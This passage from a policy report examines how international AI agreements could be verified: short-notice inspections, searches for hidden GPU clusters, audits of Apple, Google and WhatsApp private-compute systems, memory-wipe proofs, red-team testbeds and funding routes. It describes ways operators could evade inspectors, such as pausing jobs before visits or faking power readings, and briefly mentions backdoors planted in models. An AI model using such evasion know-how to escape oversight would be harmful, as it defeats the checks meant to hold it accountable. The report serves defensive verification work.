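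All of these except the monitoring software require letting in outsiders, who may be spies or may fail to protect what they learn. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* describes a taskforce that studies the risks of giving outside evaluators access to leading models. The SL5 draft requires any visitor without the company's highest clearance to have a constant escort who holds it, and requires staff to log everything the visitor does. These rules are sensible protection against a dishonest inspector, but they also let a dishonest operator's own employees lead the inspector around the building. A treaty would have to give inspectors the right to choose which parts of the building they inspect.

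### What short-notice visits achieve

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the longest experience of inspecting states that may be cheating. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors weigh and measure it, seal containers and install cameras. In countries that have accepted the Additional Protocol, inspectors can also ask to visit other places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site.

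Unpredictable timing makes a small number of visits go further. Suppose a secret training run takes 29 days, about the time 10,000 H100s would need to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If inspectors come on the first day of every third month, the operator can fit the run between two visits. If they come on *v* random days a year, the chance that at least one visit falls during the run is

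1 − (1 − 29/365)^*v*,

which is 63% for 12 visits and 95% for 36.

This calculation assumes that the inspectors would recognise the run when they arrived, and the nuclear comparison fails on this point. A state can't dismantle an enrichment plant in two hours, and a swab can pick up uranium particles from surfaces long afterwards. A training job leaves no similar physical trace, and the operator can save a checkpoint, stop the job and start running an ordinary chatbot before the inspectors get inside.

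AI models also differ from nuclear material in that they can be copied. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and if that much goes missing, the remaining stock weighs less. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would find nothing missing.

Visits still work for checking anything the operator cannot change quickly. Inspectors can count accelerators, follow cables and examine the seals on network taps, and an operator cannot remove 10,000 accelerators from a hall in two hours. The taps cover the time between visits. If the inspectors already hold fingerprints of last week's traffic, the operator cannot erase them by stopping the job when the inspectors arrive.

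Inspections of declared sites can miss undeclared work. Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors regularly checked the declared material at Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre while Iraq worked on an undeclared weapons programme, partly in other buildings on the same site. The Additional Protocol was a response to that failure. Inspectors of AI clusters would have the same problem with undeclared data centres.

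### Looking for undeclared clusters

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that most attention goes to monitoring known sites. They asked how small a hidden cluster could be before each method of finding it stopped working.

Investigators can start with sales records, because a few companies make nearly all the leading AI chips and their components. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. No hidden cluster could then be larger than that, but this limit is not reassuring, because a million H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three days. Sales records also show who owns a chip but not where it is. Epoch AI has located the buildings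 for only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. The Chip Security Act would help locate exported chips, but not those a country keeps at home.

Satellite images can reveal a cluster by its cooling equipment. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and fits into roughly 2,000 square metres, but needs tall cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a row of towers stands out. Smaller clusters are harder to detect this way. The last column of the table assumes that each accelerator performs 400 trillion operations a second, and uses the lowest training limit in the eight proposals, 10²⁴ operations.

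| H100s or equivalent | What is visible from outside | Can satellites find it if nobody hides it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | Mostly | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Doubtful | 29 days |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | No | 290 days |

The evidence for the 10-megawatt boundary is thin. It comes from one analyst's image classifier, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this, and note that intelligence agencies may do better. Newer chips will make detection harder, because they fit the same computing power into a smaller site.

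Electricity records can reveal a load that stays flat day and night. Getting them requires the power company's help, which a hostile state would not allow. At 10 megawatts, there are perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres to check worldwide, along with cryptocurrency mines and some factories. A load of 100 kilowatts cannot be picked out from those of millions of ordinary businesses.

The chance that a whistleblower reports a site depends on how many people work there, not on the size of the building. If each employee had an independent 1% chance of reporting the site in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 63% with a staff of 100 and 5% with a staff of five. The chance would be lower if a government hand-picked the staff.

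Of these methods, satellite search for large sites is the closest to ready, and tracking chips from the factory looks feasible while production stays so concentrated. If tracking worked, inspectors would have to search for existing chips only once, when an agreement began. No method comes close to meeting the most demanding rule in the eight proposals, which would require monitoring any group of more than 16 H100s, the number in two ordinary servers. All these estimates assume that owners aren't trying to hide their clusters. If they are, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 accelerators, although the larger ones would be difficult to hide.

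### What the law reaches

Laws on advanced AI mostly concern the developer and its documents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, report serious incidents and leave employees free to report safety concerns, but it doesn't provide for physical inspections of a cluster's cabling.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. But the Act's provision for evaluating these models covers access through software interfaces and source code, not entry to the data centre. The voluntary commitments that leading developers made to the White House in 2023 are weaker. The developers promised to invest in security against hackers and insiders but did not agree to let anyone inspect the result.

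### Do audits reward paperwork?

Critics of security audits argue that companies learn to produce documents instead of improving security. The current SL5 draft is open to this objection because a company could justify a high cap on outgoing data, test it once every five years and have its own security chief approve the building, and still complete all the required paperwork. Comer and Young's doubts about adding controls to a general-purpose data centre also apply to overlays. RAND's purpose-built inference data centre avoids part of this problem because it has fewer features to document.

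The best reply is that some dangerous failures are paperwork failures. At OpenAI, the people who handled an incident in July 2026 never learned the significance of related observations that one team had made in May. An auditor who followed one incident report from team to team might have noticed that such information was not being passed on.

The objection still holds for audits that only review documents. A standard can easily specify much of the remedy: a minimum number of exfiltration tests, test dates chosen by the auditor, and approval of the building by an outsider. Paying for it is harder. Insurers have some reason to insist on real tests, but they cover their clients' losses, not the harm that a stolen model does to everyone else.

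## What have working systems and trials shown?

Apple, Google and Meta run AI services whose privacy promises outsiders can partly check. Trials of claims that matter to regulators or rival states, such as what a cluster computed, are far smaller, and the most ambitious is still only planned.

### A phone that refuses unlisted software

When a request is too demanding for an iPhone's own chip, the phone sends it to Apple's servers. A server has to read the request to answer it, so Apple can't protect it with encryption that only the user can undo. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the service in June 2024, explains that an ordinary privacy promise is hard to check because a new version of a cloud service could start logging users' requests without outside researchers being able to tell.

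Apple's solution is to have the phone check the server's software. For every release of that software, Apple puts the hashes of all the code in a public log, from which it cannot remove an entry without detection. Each server attests to the software it has loaded. Before the phone sends a request, it compares the attestations of a few servers with the log, and encrypts the request only for servers that match. Phones would therefore send nothing to a server running altered software unless Apple listed that software in the log, where researchers could find it.

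Apple also publishes the software, but this can take up to 90 days after the log entry, so a phone may send data to a program that nobody outside Apple has read. The log stops Apple from denying a bad release later, though it doesn't prevent one. This again treats the operator as a covert adversary, which is deterred by the risk of being caught. That should work well on Apple because it uses privacy to sell its phones.

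Apple's servers have no remote login and no general-purpose logging, so its own engineers cannot look inside one during a fault. Unlike Intel and AMD, Apple includes attackers with physical access to a server in its threat model. It photographs the components at the factory before sealing each server, and an outside observer monitors the checks on arrival. Apple also tries to make a single captured server nearly useless to an attacker. A relay run by another company hides the phone's address, and the phone encrypts each request for only a few servers. If the phone chose 5 servers out of 10,000, an attacker who controlled one server could decrypt about one request in 2,000, and could not choose whose requests those were.

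Since October 2024, anyone with a recent Mac has been able to examine the system. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for checking the log, downloading each release, and running or modifying it in a simulated server. Apple has released the source code of some components, including the one on the phone that enforces the check. It offers up to $1 million for an attack that takes over a server remotely, and up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code. But the simulated server's security chip is also simulated, so researchers can use it to study the software but not the machines in Apple's data centers. Apple gave outside auditors early access, but its announcement doesn't report what they found.

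In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, according to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026). The servers there use Intel processors and Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, so Apple can no longer rely on having designed every important chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every piece of hardware in the Google fleet, and attestation depends on at least two independent makers wherever a compromised component could leak user data. An attacker who extracted one maker's key, as researchers did in 2025, would still have to defeat the other's. But Intel, Nvidia and Google are all American, so the arrangement would give a Chinese inspector little assurance. At the launch Apple said it would phase in the full protections over a summer preview and promised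 researchers access to live servers.

### What auditors found at Google and WhatsApp

Google's Private AI Compute also answers requests from phones, using accelerators that Google designs. Google paid the security firm NCC Group to review it. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes 100 person-days of work by ten consultants. The review did not cover the AMD-based confidential computing platform that part of the system runs on.

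Google's phones rely on Google to check the servers, rather than checking them against a public log. The phone uses a built-in public key to encrypt its request so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it. One internal Google system keeps that private key, and uses it for a server only after another internal system, Borg Prime, has checked the server's attestation. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the design protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation could still expose their data by making Borg Prime approve a modified server.

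They consider this power unavoidable, because whoever designs an AI chip could build in a backdoor. Methods of computing on encrypted data would remove the need to trust the designer, but AI inference takes millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks those methods can handle. The argument is convincing for the chips but less so for Borg Prime, since Apple has shown that phones can do that check themselves. Apple also writes the phone's software, but researchers can at least inspect the part that does the checking.

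One of the tests shows how much hired consultants can depend on the company they audit. When a program crashes, the computer may save a copy of its memory, including any user data in it. Google said it had turned this off. The consultants had no access to the live system, so Google shared a screen, crashed three programs and showed that no copy appeared. The consultants acknowledged that they had to trust Google's own tools. They also found that, under certain conditions, the timing of requests might reveal who sent them, although they rated this hard to exploit.

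At the time of the audit, Google published the hashes of its server programs but did not yet let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. Google calls the audit a "foundational step" and plans deeper independent checks.

WhatsApp's Private Processing can summarise a user's messages. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) requires that any attempt to weaken the system's privacy guarantee either stops the system or becomes publicly discoverable. A security review before the release found 28 problems, eight of them serious, according to Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025). One serious problem was that the attestation had no guarantee of freshness, which lets an operator replay an old report after changing the software. Trail of Bits also noted that outsiders couldn't rebuild the software image, so they had no easy way to connect a published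 hash with readable code. Meta addressed all the problems before the release, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp private inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026).

According to a separate review for Meta by NCC Group (2025), Cloudflare keeps the log of approved software, and Fastly runs the relay that separates users' addresses from their requests. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks* reports that Meta fixed 16 of the 21 problems the review found and accepted four as tolerable risks. Meta had still not released all the service's programs for public inspection.

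All three services protect the confidentiality of users' data by checking the integrity of the server software. These checks don't show how much computing the company does, whether it trains models elsewhere in the same building, or whether the model gives safe answers. An inspector couldn't simply add checks for these things later, because replay requires the operator to store its traffic for months, while Apple promises to delete each request as soon as it has sent the answer. A government that wanted both this kind of privacy and the ability to replay past work would have to decide which requests the operator may keep, and where.

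### Where a model came from

The campaign group Future of Life Institute and the startup Mithril Security have worked on ways to prove a model's provenance, the record of the data, code and machines that produced it. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) says that hardware could certify that a model came from particular code and data, and points to separate work on verifiable training. The prototype it describes is instead meant to let one party lease a model to another that it doesn't trust.

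The borrower runs the model on its own servers, inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The owner wants to be sure that the borrower cannot read the weights, that the usage figures are reliable, and that the owner can switch the model off. The partners published the code and a demonstration, which used Intel processors without AI accelerators. They warned that the prototype was too slow for normal use and still lacked defences against some hardware attacks. The hardware attacks are the more serious problem, because the borrower has physical access to the servers.

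EQTY Lab, a company that sells provenance software, has demonstrated a system closer to the original aim. *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* (Morrison, 2025) describes certificates that record which data and code went into each step, who ran it and on which chips. The demonstration traced a medical-imaging model called MindEye 2 from its training data to its test scores. An outside auditor could check the chain of certificates without seeing the data or repeating the work. The checks added 10% to the computing cost.

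These are the seller's own results, from a short talk. If they hold up, a regulator could replace the screenshots with something much harder to fake. But a chain of certificates covers only the steps someone chose to run through the system, so it would not reveal an earlier version of the model that performed badly if the company left it out.

Testing a finished model without exposing it is at an earlier stage. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced in March that its AI centre, CAISI, would work with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for computing on data held by different organisations. They want to run rigorous tests while keeping the model, the data or the test questions secret, and NIST hopes to base voluntary standards on the results. The announcement names the software, PySyft, but describes no experiment. Even a successful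 experiment would not show whether the cluster serves the tested model to the public.

### Filling a machine's memory with numbers

*Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes a method Amodo Design has tested for leaving a hidden job no room to store its model weights. Inspectors make the operator fill a machine's memory with prescribed numbers, then ask for the contents of random locations. A machine that had kept a secret model would be missing some of the numbers.

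Sending that many numbers over the network would be slow, so the machine calculates them from a short seed. A cheat could then throw numbers away and recalculate them when asked. To prevent this, Amodo makes each number depend on earlier ones. If location *n* depends on locations *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, its number is

*L*(*n*) = H(*n*, *L*(*p*₁), …, *L*(*p*ₖ)).

The inspectors allow about a millisecond for each reply. The processor in Amodo's test calculated 40.9 million hashes a second, or 40,900 per millisecond. Amodo therefore arranged the dependencies so that replacing a discarded number takes at least 65,536 hashes, too many for the cheat to finish in time.

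With this arrangement, the simplest way to fill 130 gibibytes of memory is to calculate 9.1 trillion numbers and keep only 4.4 billion of them, which would take about 62 hours. Dividing the memory into many small blocks cuts the time sharply.

Amodo first ran the method on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, and overwrote more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory as well as an attached disk. It then measured speeds on a server with Nvidia H200 accelerators and used them to estimate that the method would take 43 minutes on one tray of a GB200 system, not counting disks. Amodo has corrected these figures once because its first version left out part of the security requirement.

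Disks are much slower. A one-terabyte drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160 mebibytes a second when Amodo filled it completely. At that rate, the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system would take about a day. If inspectors wanted a wipe every month, the operator would lose 0.1% of its computing time if each wipe took 43 minutes, and 3.3% if each took a full day.

The experiments also help answer a question Cankaya left open, whether timing can distinguish a machine's own memory from its neighbour's. A one-millisecond limit cannot, because these data centres' networks deliver data within microseconds. Amodo says the memory of every connected machine must therefore be full at the same moment. For a training cluster, that means stopping tens of thousands of accelerators together, along with network switches whose memory Amodo doesn't yet know how to wipe.

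Some memory also can't be wiped because it holds the wiping program and the drivers. Amodo aims to keep this below one gibibyte, which is too little to hold a leading model on one machine, but a terabyte of weights split across a few thousand machines would take up only a fraction of a gibibyte on each. A red team could usefully test whether an operator could fit the weights alongside the drivers. So far, only the designers have tested the method.

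### Sixteen GPUs and a team paid to break them

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the trial that comes closest to what an inspector would need. Lucid, which develops verification technology, plans to install its equipment on two servers, each with eight H100s, at a government-funded research institute. The servers would do real work for the institute during the trial.

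A small computer in each server would start before everything else, check the firmware and sign power readings. A special network card would limit the traffic and record its volume and pattern, but not its content. Another machine would compare all these signals with a signed list of declared jobs and issue a receipt. Cankaya's taps instead fingerprint the content so that inspectors can replay it later. Lucid's design protects privacy better but gives weaker evidence of what a job computed, so Lucid also intends to build and test a replay system.

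The table pairs each of the three claims with the planned attacks that threaten it most directly.

| Claim | Evidence | Planned attacks | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the computing happens | Identity anchored in hardware, with audits of the location | Swapping firmware, physical tampering | Detect an unauthorised move |
| How the operator uses the chips | Job list compared with power and network readings | Faked power readings, hidden network routes | Estimate computing from power to within 10%, and detect traffic above the limit |
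| Which model the server has loaded | TEE attestation | Forged attestations | No separate target |

Lucid has also promised to fix every serious vulnerability that the testers find.

The red team's rules are better than those at Google or WhatsApp. The institute decides how to attack the system, and Lucid doesn't see the plan in advance. They agree on publication terms before testing begins, and the results are published even if the system fails. The institute also has the servers in its own building, so its testers should be able to try what a cheating operator would, including the physical attacks that chip makers exclude.

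These are still intentions. Lucid has given itself 18 months and says the result will not be good enough for a treaty. It also cites a progress report by Amodo that rates tap installation, replay server security and physical security as behind schedule, and says that nobody has begun red-teaming replay.

The 10% target would allow much more work to go undetected on a large cluster. An error of 10% could hide the work of fewer than two accelerators in a cluster of 16, but 10,000 in a cluster of 100,000, enough to reach the EU's training threshold within a month. Random errors on separate servers would largely cancel out, but an operator who had learned how to make every server's readings 10% too low could still hide the full 10%.

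An AI inspector also uses power readings. It is a program that infers what kind of job a cluster is running from its electricity use and chip activity. Ansari reports 95% accuracy for such software with operators who had nothing to hide. Even with honest operators, a 5% error rate would mislabel about 50 jobs a day on a cluster that runs 1,000, and someone would have to investigate each mislabelled job that resembled a violation. Lucid's plan to attack the power readings with fakes would test the harder case of a dishonest operator, since even a well-trained inspector will draw false conclusions from false readings.

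### From two servers to twelve thousand

Meta's cluster of 83,000 accelerators is about 5,200 times the size of Lucid's testbed and uses chips that are a generation newer. Lucid calls the step from two servers to 100,000 accelerators "unsolved", and expects the hardest parts to be the number of added devices and checking their installation.

Lucid's two-server testbed can show whether a skilled attacker gets past the equipment, but it is too small to show how often an honest operator would be wrongly suspected of tampering. If 1% of the special network cards developed a fault each year that looked like tampering, Lucid would expect to see one such fault in 50 years. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators in eight-chip servers, with one card per server, would have 12,500 cards and a suspicious fault about every three days.

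Apple and Google avoid most of this difficulty because their privacy promises cover individual requests. Each request involves only a few servers, so adding servers to the system doesn't make a privacy check harder. By contrast, a claim about everything a training cluster did depends on every server, card and cable in it. A trial with 1,000 accelerators would have 125 cards and, at the same fault rate, about one false alarm a year, which would at least let inspectors and an operator practise resolving one.

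## Who pays for infrastructure that is neither research nor product?

At $30,000 each, the chips for a trial with 1,000 accelerators would cost about $30 million. One prominent proposal budgets the same amount over three years for developing the checking equipment, so whoever runs the trial will probably have to borrow the cluster. The clearest public record of funding for checking clusters is a set of philanthropic grants from 2024, worth about $4.6 million. Governments have announced much larger programmes, mostly for related fields, but none includes funding to equip large working clusters.

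### A tap between the paper and the factory

Suppose a small company wants to build a network tap that two rival states could rely on. Its engineers could probably make a demonstration device in a few months. The company would then have to make the tap work with much faster cables, find a factory that could produce thousands of copies, and hire a red team to attack them. If the red team got through, the company would have to redesign the tap and pay for another attack. Cankaya (2026), in *Research Note*, lists some of the open questions, including whether the fastest cables carry enough light to split and whether manufacturers could make secure taps quickly enough, and calls for pilots, starting with a cluster that only runs finished models.

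Little of this work leads to papers. Academic credit is possible, since Cankaya and colleagues' paper on a secure gateway is listed at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. But that paper describes an architecture and a simulation. Researchers get much less credit for the third revision of a circuit board, or for reporting that a red team tried for six weeks to break it and failed.

The finished tap would have no obvious buyer either. A cluster's owner gains nothing from a device that reports on the cluster unless someone requires the report. The most likely customers are states with an AI agreement to check. Suppose development costs $5 million, an agreement would bring the company $50 million before those costs, and investors see a 5% chance of an agreement in time. The expected return is then $2.5 million, half of what they would have to invest. Harack and colleagues point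 out that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can verify it, so negotiators may in turn want to see a working tap before they promise anything that requires one.

Even if the tap sold, its developer could not keep the benefit to itself. A Chinese inspector would trust an American design only after studying it, and anyone who can study it closely can copy it. A patent would offer little protection against a rival government. But this argument is stronger for companies than for states. A government that wanted the option of a treaty could pay for all the development itself and let its rival copy the result, because a treaty would require working equipment on both sides anyway.

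Some of the equipment already exists, but only in small numbers. Secure facilities use filters that stop power lines from carrying signals out of the building. According to Cankaya, manufacturers assemble and test the best of these filters mostly by hand, for owners who want almost no leakage. An agreement would need cheaper filters for every monitored data centre, but these could allow small leaks. Redesigning a filter for mass production involves little new science, and manufacturers have no market for the new design until somebody orders it.

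### What are customers already buying?

A more optimistic view is that businesses will pay for verification because they want it for themselves. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, makes part of that case. It says AI developers want to make believable claims about their models, data-centre companies want to show that nobody has tampered with their customers' jobs, and customers want to know they are getting the model they were promised. IFP compares today's AI market with the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers held back because they couldn't tell how worn a car was.

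Whether that demand would pay for checking a cluster depends on the property.

| Property | Who wants it now | What a treaty inspector would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Users' data stays private | Apple, Google and Meta build it into their services, and cloud customers can rent it | Evidence of what the cluster computed |
| Nobody steals the weights | Developers, to protect their investment | Evidence against a dishonest operator |
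| The promised model gave the answer | Customers who suspect a cheap provider | Evidence about all the other jobs |
| The chips are in a permitted country | Nvidia, which is making foreign neoclouds install its location software | Protection against an owner who tampers with the chips |
| No undeclared training took place | No obvious commercial buyer | Nearly everything |

Most commercial demand is for verifying only the servers a customer uses. A hospital, for example, only cares about the server that handles its notes, whereas a treaty inspector has to account for all of an operator's servers.

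Existing products also suggest that commercial demand for protection against physical attacks is weak. Companies have been buying confidential computing for years, yet Intel and AMD still exclude physical attacks of the kind that researchers demonstrated in 2025 from the threats their products are designed to stop. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, argues in its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* that typical private companies are not looking for ways to break the rules, and that outsiders can check them without special hardware. If that is right, a sealed case that resists its owner has hardly any ordinary commercial market.

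Developers have a strong interest in protecting their weights, but they may still buy too little protection. Nevo, who helped write RAND's scale of security levels, gives an example in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a plan published through IFP. A foreign state could plant a backdoor in a model for use in wartime. The developer would lose no profit in peacetime, so it has little commercial reason to pay for the defence. A developer that spends heavily on security also falls behind competitors that don't.

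In January 2026, the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* also asked companies who was likely to buy better protection and how much investment the threats justified.

Commercial demand still lowers the cost to public and philanthropic funders. It has already helped fund attestation on accelerators and encrypted links between them, and designers of a treaty system can build on both. That leaves those funders to pay for the parts that only an outsider who distrusts the owner would want, such as taps on every cable and tests by attackers who have the owner's access to the building.

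### Which money suits which job?

A research grant suits a question that one group can answer and publish, such as how much light a splitter can divert before the receiver makes errors. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* offers grants of this kind, typically from $10,000 to over $300,000. Its interests include confidential computing with secure boot and hardware attestation. It covers overheads only up to 10% of direct research costs, which suits a few programmers better than a company that runs a workshop. IFP warns that unconnected academic grants would produce slow, incremental work with little relevance to leading hardware. If different universities study the splitter, the hashing chip and the power supply, nobody is responsible for combining them into one device.

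In a DARPA-style programme, one director receives a goal and a budget and funds several teams that try different approaches. ARIA runs such programmes in Britain, with £10 million to £100 million for each, according to ARIA's *Funding*. In its current cybersecurity call, teams will work in eight-week sprints, and a central red team will attack each system they verify. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* says that applicants will be judged partly on whether they can bring their results into large-scale use. A programme for taps could adopt the same rules. This approach is most useful while several designs are still plausible. For a sealed case, one team could try a mesh that triggers the chip's destruction, while another tried seals that only record tampering.

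Once the design is clearer, a focused research organisation (FRO) may make faster progress. An FRO is a time-limited non-profit with a full-time team that builds one technical public good. This structure suits a FlexHEG because its parts depend heavily on one another, so the engineers who design the cooling and the sealed case, for example, need to work together. Longview Philanthropy considered giving an FRO $2 million to $10 million to produce working FlexHEGs within two to three years. Petrie and Aarne estimated that a working system would cost $10 million to $100 million, so the FRO would probably have needed a second funder before it finished.

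Philanthropists can pay for equipment that only a future treaty would use, since they don't have to earn a return. They can also decide quickly. Longview first asked applicants for at most 300 words, and aimed to decide within three months of a full application. It was willing to fund companies without taking shares in them, though it strongly preferred published designs.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) describes a selection method that favours projects at least one adviser is excited about, even if the others are not. Each adviser estimates how much good additional money would do at each applicant, and the donors decide how far to rely on each adviser. This is useful in a field where few people can judge a tamper-resistant enclosure, but the grants are too small to pay for a production line.

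A company that can afford to build a tap may be unable to afford a rack of accelerators to test it on, so a public testbed would help. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* describes one, the Scaling Inference Lab, which assembles working racks that each contain one unproven component and lets real users run models on them. The lab's purpose is to make AI hardware cheaper. A similar lab could put a tap or a sealed case in each rack and measure how much it slowed or heated the machines. It would also have to let red teams damage the equipment. Nevo wants a US agency to maintain testbeds where specialists can try to break into AI hardware and look for signals that leak from it.

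Prizes are another way to pay attackers. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) sets aside an initial £8 million for contests between AI agents, in which some entrants will only try to make other agents break their security rules. Hardware contests cost more to run because each team needs a device to attack. At $5,000 a unit, the ceiling for the 2024 FlexHEG prototype, devices for 20 teams would cost $100,000. Even a small funder could afford that, though skilled attackers would also expect payment for their time.

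None of these instruments gives the company a customer, but a government can become one by promising to buy. In June 2026 the British government committed £150 million in advance to novel AI chips for a national supercomputer, according to *A decisive shift to power British AI*, published by DSIT, the government's science and technology department. A government could similarly promise to buy 1,000 taps at $10,000 each if they survived a published red-team test. The company would then know that a working tap would bring in $10 million in sales, and the government would buy no taps if every design failed.

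Venture capital suits products that already have customers, such as private inference or a service that locates chips. The British government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund operates like a venture capital firm. It chose the startup Callosum for its first equity investment, according to DSIT's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. Callosum is also a partner in the Scaling Inference Lab, so one company can have both a testbed and an investor. An investor in a network tap for verifying a treaty would still depend on the treaty for a return.

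A legal mandate can create the market directly. Three days before the Chip Security Act got its final approval for the joint defence bill, Nvidia announced that foreign neoclouds would have to install its location software. The timing doesn't prove that the Act caused the decision, but it is consistent with a company building and distributing a check once it expects a law to require one. A mandate can also make buyers choose the cheapest device that satisfies its wording. Legislators therefore need a test that separates good taps from bad ones, and somebody has to pay to develop that test before there is a market. The sensible order is to fund prototypes and attacks on them, then promise to buy the designs that survive, and only then require them by law.

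### Two plans from the Institute for Progress

IFP has published two plans that combine several of these instruments. The hardware plan would spend about $30 million over three years on a guarantee processor and sealed case like those in the FlexHEG design. The same equipment would help check a chip's location, the computing used in training, and whether a model had passed a safety test. The money could go to a DARPA-style programme, which could explore several approaches at once, or to an FRO, which IFP expects to be faster and more focused.

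The target is level 5 or 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, where a prototype works in a realistic setting but is not ready for mass production. The developers would consult chip designers, cloud companies and AI developers throughout, and industry would later build the equipment to open specifications. IFP argues that the market won't produce this equipment in time for the data centres built over the next few years, because no existing company has the right mix of skills, money and incentives.

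The plan's author has also written reports on FlexHEG, so its budget comes from an advocate of the technology. The sum is towards the lower end of Petrie and Aarne's range. The plan's argument that cryptographic proofs are "egregiously expensive" for AI has weakened since IFP published it, because FlashProve can now prove a short answer in about nine seconds on one accelerator. There is still a case for hardware, because a proof about one answer can't show that the cluster did nothing else.

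By the end of the third year, the developers would have a tested prototype and a specification. They would then face the harder problem of convincing a chip maker to give up space on its product and accept an outsider's processor beside it. IFP hopes that a demonstration will lead industry to agree on standards. That could happen for functions customers already want, such as protecting model weights. For limits on training, a government would probably have to promise purchases or pass a law, and the $30 million doesn't cover either.

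Nevo's plan covers much more of the data centre and would cost far more. It is meant to make SL5 protection available in case the United States decides it is needed, without requiring companies to adopt it now. The White House would coordinate the work over two to three years. DARPA would pay for ways to rewrite insecure software and prove it correct. DARPA and the National Science Foundation would fund the development of new security hardware to readiness level 5 or higher. Federal grants for small businesses would help turn anti-tamper technology, some of which the government has kept to itself, into commercial parts. Intelligence and military hackers would test strategically important AI systems by attacking them every three months.

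Construction would begin with small pilot facilities that run finished models but do not train large ones. The pilots would host real government work while engineers tested the security measures. If they succeeded, the government would own full-scale SL5 data centres and operate them with private partners, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. RAND's 2026 design for a secure inference data centre would suit the pilot stage.

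This plan doesn't need to find a buyer, because its first customer is the government, which wants to protect its own models. That should make it easier to fund than treaty verification, despite the price. The two share some hardware, such as sealed cases and limits on outgoing data. But because SL5 treats the operator as the defender, a government could pay for all of it and still be unable to convince a foreign inspector that no forbidden training took place.

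### Announced, recommended and awarded

Headline sums often combine money already paid with money funders only hope to spend, and they mix different kinds of contribution. For example, Nvidia promised British AI safety research $250 million over five years in October 2026. According to *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* (Dina, 2026), the contribution is access to computers through Nvidia's cloud partners, and the parties have not agreed anything yet. Cloud access would help someone test proof software, but it wouldn't let them fit a tap or open a server.

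One smaller grant went directly to FlexHEG prototypes. Longterm Wiki's *To support work on prototyping flexible hardware-enabled [chip] governors, or “FlexHEGs* records that the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn gave the company Saturn Data $500,000 in 2024 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, separately from the Fund's main FlexHEG round.

ARIA is working with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design to build an "Arena" for the Scaling Trust contests, according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*. ARIA had planned to open it in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects early 2027. In the table, "direct" means the money is for checking how AI chips or clusters behave. "Partly" means it covers some of the necessary technology, and "adjacent" means work with another purpose may produce useful parts.

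| Funder and programme | Sum | Date | Recipients | Stage | Cluster verification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, FlexHEG round | $4.1m | 2024 | Amodo Design, Earendil, TamperSec, universities and others | Recommended, though some grants might not happen | Direct |
| Jaan Tallinn, grant listed by Longterm Wiki | $500,000 | 2024 | Saturn Data | Recorded as a grant | Direct |
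| Longview Philanthropy, hardware call | $2m–$10m expected | Now closed | None named in the call | Announced | Direct |
| Foresight Institute, security call | $4.5m–$5.5m a year | Terms as of October 2025 | Past projects on AI security, without individual sums | Annual budget, with the focus changing | Partly |
| UK government, joint secure-infrastructure programme | Not stated | January 2026 | None | Request for information, not an offer of funding | Partly |
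| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59m, with a £20m cybersecurity call | Call issued May 2026 | Three to six teams sought, at £2.5m–£3.5m each | Programme running, call open | Adjacent |
| ARIA, Scaling Trust | £49.8m | Call issued February 2026 | Arena partners and research teams | Some projects funded, call open | Adjacent |
| ARIA, Scaling Inference Lab | £50m, plus £20m from government | Under way in 2026 | CommonAI, working with Callosum, Lumai, Oriole Networks and Quettaflop AI | Funding committed | Adjacent |

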